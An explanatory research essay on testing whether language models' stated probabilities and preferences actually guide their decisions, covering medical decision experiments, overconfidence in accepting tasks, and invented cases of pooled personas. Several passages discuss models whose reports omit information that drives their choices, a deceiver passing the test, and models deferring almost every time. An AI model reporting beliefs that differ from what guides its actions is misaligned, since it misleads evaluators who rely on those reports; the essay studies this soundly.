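The test allows for agents that are only roughly rational. For each action a, such an agent sets a probability q_a of taking it, and it chooses these probabilities to maximize

Σ q_a · E_a − C(q), with E_a = Σ P(θ | x) · u(a, θ)

E_a is the expected utility of action a, and C is a penalty that can stop the agent from always taking the best action. Different penalties describe different imperfections, such as random slips or reluctance to depart from a usual policy.

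The utility u may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the record x. Without this restriction, the formula would fit any decisions. If a persona prompt is part of x and changes u, the combined data no longer come from a single agent that meets the restriction, even if each persona meets it on its own.

One condition that follows from the formula is that, once we know the reported probability, we learn nothing more about the outcome from the action. The record affects q only through P, so two patients with the same probability have the same chance of each action, and the agent's choice is otherwise random. If the patients whom a model treats turn out to be ill more often than untreated patients with the same reported probability, its decisions used information missing from the reports.

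An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random would also meet this condition, so the other condition is that choices move with beliefs. Let q_a be the probability that the model takes action a, and let d_a be the utility of that action when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is well. With losses of 1 for a false diagnosis or a missed illness and 0.2 for deferral, d is 1 for diagnosing the illness, −1 for ruling it out and 0 for deferring. The sum Σ q_a d_a is then the chance of diagnosing minus the chance of ruling out, and it must never fall as the probability of illness rises. Suppose a model diagnoses 10% of the time and rules out 50% of the time when the probability of illness is 30%, and does so 45% and 10% of the time when it is 70%. The sum rises from −0.4 to 0.35, which meets the condition.

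To see why, let q be the agent's choice probabilities at belief p and q′ those at a higher belief p′. Each set is the best one for its own belief, so swapping them can't raise the agent's total score over the two cases. The penalties are the same before and after the swap and cancel out, which leaves

(p′ − p) · (Σ q′_a d_a − Σ q_a d_a) ≥ 0

Since p′ is larger than p, the second bracket can't be negative. Researchers don't know the real values of d, so they search for any values that make the sum rise from one group of reports to the next.

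Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse. If the choices move with the reports in this way, then by a theorem about convex functions, some penalty C makes the observed choice frequencies optimal at every reported probability. An imaginary agent that believes the reports and chooses with those frequencies would reproduce the whole pattern of reports, choices and outcomes, because the model's choices carry no further information about the outcome. The two conditions are therefore jointly necessary and sufficient, and no further analysis of the same data could distinguish the model from this agent. But a sufficiently skilled deceiver could also pass, so passing only means that the test has not refuted the reports.

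### Sixteen tests and their results

The researchers applied the test to four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, which gives 16 combinations of task and model setup. For each combination they took 200 cases and asked for a probability and a decision five times, in separate conversations. They did not request a persona in the prompts.

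In all 16 combinations, the decisions carried information about the outcome that the reports did not. The researchers measured how much by predicting each outcome from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error by 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. The reduction was 15% for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In half of the combinations the reduction was not reliably above zero, so some of the violations are small. Correcting the reports for systematic over- or underestimation did not remove the violations.

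Yamin and colleagues conclude that an agent with such results must "know more than they say". But reports that are merely unreliable would produce the same result. When the researchers repeated a question about the same record, the answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model is 60% sure that one patient is ill and 80% sure that another is, but sometimes reports 70% for both. The second patient is still more likely to be treated and more likely to be ill, so the decision adds information to the report even though the model has hidden nothing.

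Choices moved clearly with the reported probability in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others the results were also compatible with no movement, and for Llama on fever the choices violated the condition. No model passed the strict version on diabetes. The nine successes count against the idea that the model produces each answer in isolation, because the reports and the decisions came from different conversations. A sceptic can reply that both conversations contained the same record, and that an alarming record might prompt both a high reported probability and a "yes" without any belief linking them.

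Another consistency test involves only a model's reported probabilities. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of being over 70, and puts the risk of heart disease at 80% if the patient is over 70 and 30% otherwise. Its estimate of the overall risk should then be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. When Yamin and colleagues asked for such figures, the models' answers usually disagreed with each other by much more than those of an ordinary statistical predictor. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A finding that a model is inconsistent can therefore refer to different failures, and a failure on this test isn't evidence about whether the model's beliefs guide its choices.

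### Costs that models state and costs that fit their decisions

A similar mismatch appears when models describe their own preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues found that stated costs matched fewer decisions than fitted costs did, but the gap varied a lot. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the stated costs matched 24% of decisions and the fitted costs matched 82%. When Llama stated its costs for a specific patient, they matched 60% of its decisions, nearly the same as the 61% matched by the fitted costs.

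Some of the gap between the models' advice and their decisions may be the difference between advising and acting, rather than an inability to report their own preferences. The models were asked what the relative costs "should be", and the general version of the prompt framed the question as part of designing a clinical decision support system. People also recommend rules that they don't follow themselves. The advice might come from a different persona than the decision, although nothing in the prompts requested one.

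The fitted costs are also less informative in some tasks because the models almost always deferred, which makes the fitted cost of deferral close to zero. A model that deferred every time would match such costs in 100% of cases, but its decisions would reveal almost nothing about how it weighs a false alarm against a missed illness. This probably explains why, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the stated costs matched none.

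When the decision prompt included the model's own earlier probability, the model deferred less often, its implied costs shifted, and its decisions became more consistent. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of decisions that matched its refitted costs rose from 75% to 100%. A model can achieve this by applying a cut-off to the probability in the prompt, so the improvement doesn't establish that the same probability had guided its earlier decisions.

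To find out what such a prompt changes, Yamin and colleagues compared predicted with actual improvements. They first told models which costs to use, and predicted how much the models' losses would fall if they adopted those costs and kept their beliefs. These predictions correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. When they instead supplied the correct probabilities and assumed that only the beliefs would change, the correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they also used costs refitted after the prompt. That higher figure is partly to be expected, because the refitted costs came from the same decisions they were supposed to explain, but the negative correlation is enough to show that the prompt did more than correct a belief.

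It doesn't follow that the model's values changed. The decision prompt asked whether the model *can* make a decision, rather than offering deferral as an option with a stated penalty, and the researchers counted "no" as deferral. An agent with fixed preferences might reasonably say that it can't decide from a short description but can once someone supplies a probability. The prompt also said the probability "has been estimated", which could suggest that another clinician had already examined the patient.

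### Decisions with known stakes

Some of this ambiguity disappears when the prompt states the stakes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine programming jobs, one after another. A model could decline a job or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. Earlier jobs and their results remained in the conversation. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success, p, and decided whether to accept. The expected profit from accepting is p − (1 − p), so an agent that cares only about average profit should accept whenever p is above 50%.

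All the models were overconfident. Barkan and colleagues selected jobs so that each model could do about half of them, but the models' average estimates of their chance of success stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. The researchers fitted a utility function to each model, to allow for different attitudes to risk, and found that the decisions were roughly consistent with maximizing expected utility given those estimates. The models lost money mostly because their estimates were too high, and much less because their decisions didn't follow from the estimates.

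Barkan and colleagues show that stated confidence strongly predicts decisions. This is compatible with the failures in all 16 medical tests, because independence also requires that the decisions contain no information about the outcome beyond what the stated confidence provides.

Claude Sonnet 3.5's results show why the length of the conversation matters. By the fifth job, it accepted only about half of the offers, but its stated confidence had fallen much less. The researchers attribute such results to risk aversion. Each of the 512 series began without this history, and Claude was much more willing to accept at the start, so a cut-off fitted to the later jobs would have mispredicted the early ones. Claude's caution in the later jobs was a property of the conversation, although the tendency to become cautious after losses may be a property of the Assistant or the network.

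Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate bad beliefs from failure to act on them. They gave models invented data sets in which the correct probability is known, and stated the cost of each mistake. Then they divided the avoidable loss into two parts:

total loss = belief loss + residual

The belief loss is the extra loss from acting on the reported probability instead of the correct one. The residual is the loss from the model's actual decision minus the loss from acting on its report. It is negative when the actual decision was better than acting on the report would have been.

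GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly errors on the simplest problems, but without reasoning it had large residuals even on those. To find the cause, the researchers gave the model the probability and asked only for the decision. With reasoning, it reliably took the best action, so its residuals on harder problems probably arose because it reported one belief and acted on another. Without reasoning, it took the best action given that probability 87% to 90% of the time, which suggests that it also had trouble applying the costs.

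When Sun and colleagues trained models only to report accurate probabilities, the models' decisions did not necessarily improve. Training them only to decide well improved the decisions without a matching improvement in the reports. If both answers came from one belief stored in the network, improving that belief should help with both. The training may instead have taught the models how to answer one type of question, and the gains did depend on using the same answer format in training and testing. Either way, a researcher can't assume that the reported probability is the one the decision was based on.

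### Three invented cases

The following cases use invented numbers to illustrate how far the standard calculations can mislead when the data come from more than one persona.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have an 80% risk of illness and the other half a 20% risk. A reporter persona can't tell the two types apart and gives every patient 50%. An actor persona can, and treats only the high-risk patients. The reporter is perfectly calibrated, since half of the patients are ill, and the actor's decisions are sensible. But a researcher who combines the reports with the decisions will find that 80% of treated patients are ill and only 20% of untreated ones, though all had the same reported risk, so illness is not independent of the decision given the report. Adding the decision as a predictor reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, or by 36%, more than twice the average reduction that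 Yamin and colleagues found for heart disease.

The division of losses also gives a strange result here. Suppose needless treatment has a loss of 10 and a missed illness a loss of 12. At the reported probability of 50%, the expected loss is 5 from treating and 6 from not treating, so acting on the reports would mean treating everyone. For a low-risk patient, whose chance of illness is 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8 from treating and 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 from not treating. The belief loss is therefore 5.6 and the residual −5.6, and the total is zero because the actor correctly chose not to treat. A single persona that said less than it knew would produce the same figures. To distinguish the cases, the researcher has to ask the actor for probabilities. If it answers 80% and 20%, the mismatch came from combining two personas. If it also answers 50%, its own reports leave out information that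 guides its choices.

Now suppose two personas have strong and opposite preferences between a parrot and a kayak. One picks the parrot 95% of the time and supplies 70% of the data, and the other picks it 5% of the time and supplies the rest. The parrot wins

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

of the comparisons. In a logit model, which resembles the Thurstonian one but uses a slightly different curve, the utility gap is the logarithm of the odds. The pooled data give ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75, whereas the personas' own gaps are +2.94 and −2.94. The researcher would report one chooser with a mild preference for parrots, and no such chooser exists. The 0.75 isn't even the weighted average of the two gaps, which is 1.18.

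Pooling can also make the model's preference appear to reverse when neither persona's preference has changed. If a new prompt leads the second persona to supply 70% of the answers, the parrot's share falls to 32% and the fitted gap becomes −0.75.

Finally, suppose two surgeons are deciding whether to operate on patients who may have a heart condition. The bold surgeon operates to correct the condition, so she operates on 20% of patients when the risk of having it is 20% and on 80% when the risk is 80%. The cautious surgeon fears that patients with the condition won't survive the operation, so he operates on 80% of patients at the lower risk and 20% at the higher. If they supply equal amounts of data, the pooled rate is 50% at both levels of risk. The pooled choices therefore don't depend on belief at all, even though each surgeon's choices depend strongly on it.

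Flat choices satisfy the weak version of the second condition because the sum never falls, but they lack the strict increase that would show beliefs influencing choices. Yamin and colleagues could not establish a strict increase in six combinations. This may have a similar cause, but near-constant deferral is a more likely one, since they never asked for different personas.

The parrot and surgeon data can pass both conditions in their weak forms, provided both personas report the same probabilities and which persona answers is unrelated to who is ill. The result therefore can't show how many agents supplied the answers, because two incompatible personas can pass the test and two that are each coherent can fail it together.

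### How each view reads the numbers

The table sets out what the same results would mean if different candidates held the beliefs and preferences.

| Bearer | Stated confidence | Fitted utility scale | Report and choice disagree | A new prompt shifts the answers | Where the result should hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The network's belief, perhaps badly reported | The network's values, if they recur under every persona | The network uses information it doesn't report | It received new information, or its preferences depend on context | All conversations and personas |
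| Assistant | The Assistant's belief | The Assistant's preferences | The Assistant describes itself badly, or another persona gave one answer | The Assistant changed its mind or stopped answering | New conversations near the default |
| Prompted persona | The character's belief, or only its manner of speaking | The character's preferences | Two characters may have answered | A different character answered | New questions under the same persona |
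| Virtual instance | A belief in one conversation | A summary of many similar agents | Two agents may differ | A new agent answered, or the same one learned something | The rest of that conversation |
| Nobody | A response to the question | A regularity in the answers | Two questions produced two answers | The format changed | The same wording and format |

For confidence, the views differ most on which diagnoses a reported probability can help interpret. If the network holds the belief, a reader can use the doctor's 70% to interpret the surgeon's diagnosis, because both come from the same believer. If the surgeon is a separate believer, the reader has to use her own 90%. If each conversation has its own believer, even a second conversation with the same prompt may have a slightly different belief. The 10-point spread in repeated reports could then be real disagreement between virtual instances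 instead of error. Yamin and colleagues averaged five reports for each case, which makes sense if the reports are noisy readings of one belief. Averaging changed the fitted cost ratios by less than 2%, so the choice between the two interpretations hardly matters for estimating them.

Utility scales are more sensitive to the choice of bearer. A scale fitted in the default persona may predict that persona's new choices very well, as it did for GPT-4o, but on the network view it must also predict the choices of other personas. Evidence that personas share some machinery for representing preferences doesn't show that it will, because the same direction in Gemma gave a task different scores under different characters. On the virtual instance view, a scale fitted to thousands of conversations resembles a survey of a population. It can be accurate and useful, but it is one agent's utility function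 only if the instances have nearly the same preferences.

When a model's report and its choice disagree, the next experiment depends on which view the researcher holds. Someone who thinks the network contains information missing from its reports should look for it in the activations. Someone who suspects that the report and the choice came from different personas should repeat both questions with the persona fixed. Someone who thinks each conversation has a separate holder of beliefs should ask for the probability and the decision in the same conversation, and accept that the first answer may influence the second. The sceptic should reword one question and see whether the mismatch changes.

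For the 16 medical tests, the two-persona explanation is possible but not especially likely. "What is the probability?" might bring out a statistician persona, and "Can you make a decision?" a cautious clinician. But Lu and colleagues found that models stay close to the Assistant in short, practical exchanges, and the medical prompts were short and practical. A simpler explanation is that the reports are noisy, or that the Assistant's reports omit some of what it uses.

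The shift after researchers supplied a probability is harder to attribute. It could be the Assistant responding sensibly to a question about whether it can decide, or a format effect of the kind the sceptic expects. Costs fitted to decisions without a stated probability poorly predicted decisions with one, so researchers should not present them as the model's costs in general, whoever holds the preferences.

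### Checks before attributing an attitude

A researcher can avoid the mistake in the reporter case by using the same persona in both elicitations. If the surgeon makes the decisions, the prompt for probabilities should also specify the surgeon persona. The researcher should then check that the model has adopted it, for instance with questions about an unrelated subject, because models sometimes play a professional role while still answering as the Assistant.

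Comparing each persona's decisions with every persona's reports is also useful. If the surgeon's reported probabilities predict her diagnoses better than the Assistant's do, that is some evidence that she acts on a belief of her own. If the Assistant's probabilities predict her diagnoses just as well once the researcher allows for differences in how bad each persona considers different mistakes, the prompt may have changed what the surgeon prefers or how she talks, but not what she believes.

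Making the two prompts more alike does not always help. In one of their checks, Yamin and colleagues said how bad each mistake would be in the prompt for the probability as well as the one for the decision. For three of the four models, the resulting probabilities were a worse summary of what guided the decisions than those from the plain prompt. Perhaps the models raised or lowered the probabilities to account for the added information, as a person might exaggerate a risk to make sure someone acts on it. Matching the prompts is meant to keep the persona the same, but extra information in a prompt can interfere with the reported probability even if the persona doesn't change.

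The parrot case is a reason to fit each persona separately before pooling, and then to test both versions on choices left out of the fit. There, the pooled model assigns the observed choices a geometric mean probability of 0.53, while the separate models assign them 0.82. If separate fits predict no better than the pooled one, pooling is harmless and has the advantage of using more data. Testing on new choices also guards against mistaking chance differences between small samples for differences between personas.

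This is harder when nobody requested the personas and the researcher doesn't know which answers belong together. One approach is to ask for two similar choices in the same conversation. If one agent picks the parrot at random 68% of the time, two independent choices will agree in 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 56% of conversations. If one of the two personas answers throughout each conversation, the choices will agree in about 90%. Models may also repeat their first answer for consistency, so the second question should look different but test a preference of about the same strength.

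The last check is to state whose preference the claim describes. The invented claim "GPT-5 considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm" could refer to the weights, the Assistant or a few hundred separate conversations. A more careful version would be "In new conversations about one patient, with no persona prompt and no stated probability, GPT-5's default persona decided as if a missed illness were three times as bad." To attribute the ratio to the network, a researcher would have to show that it stays near three when the surgeon, and characters much less like the Assistant, make the decisions.
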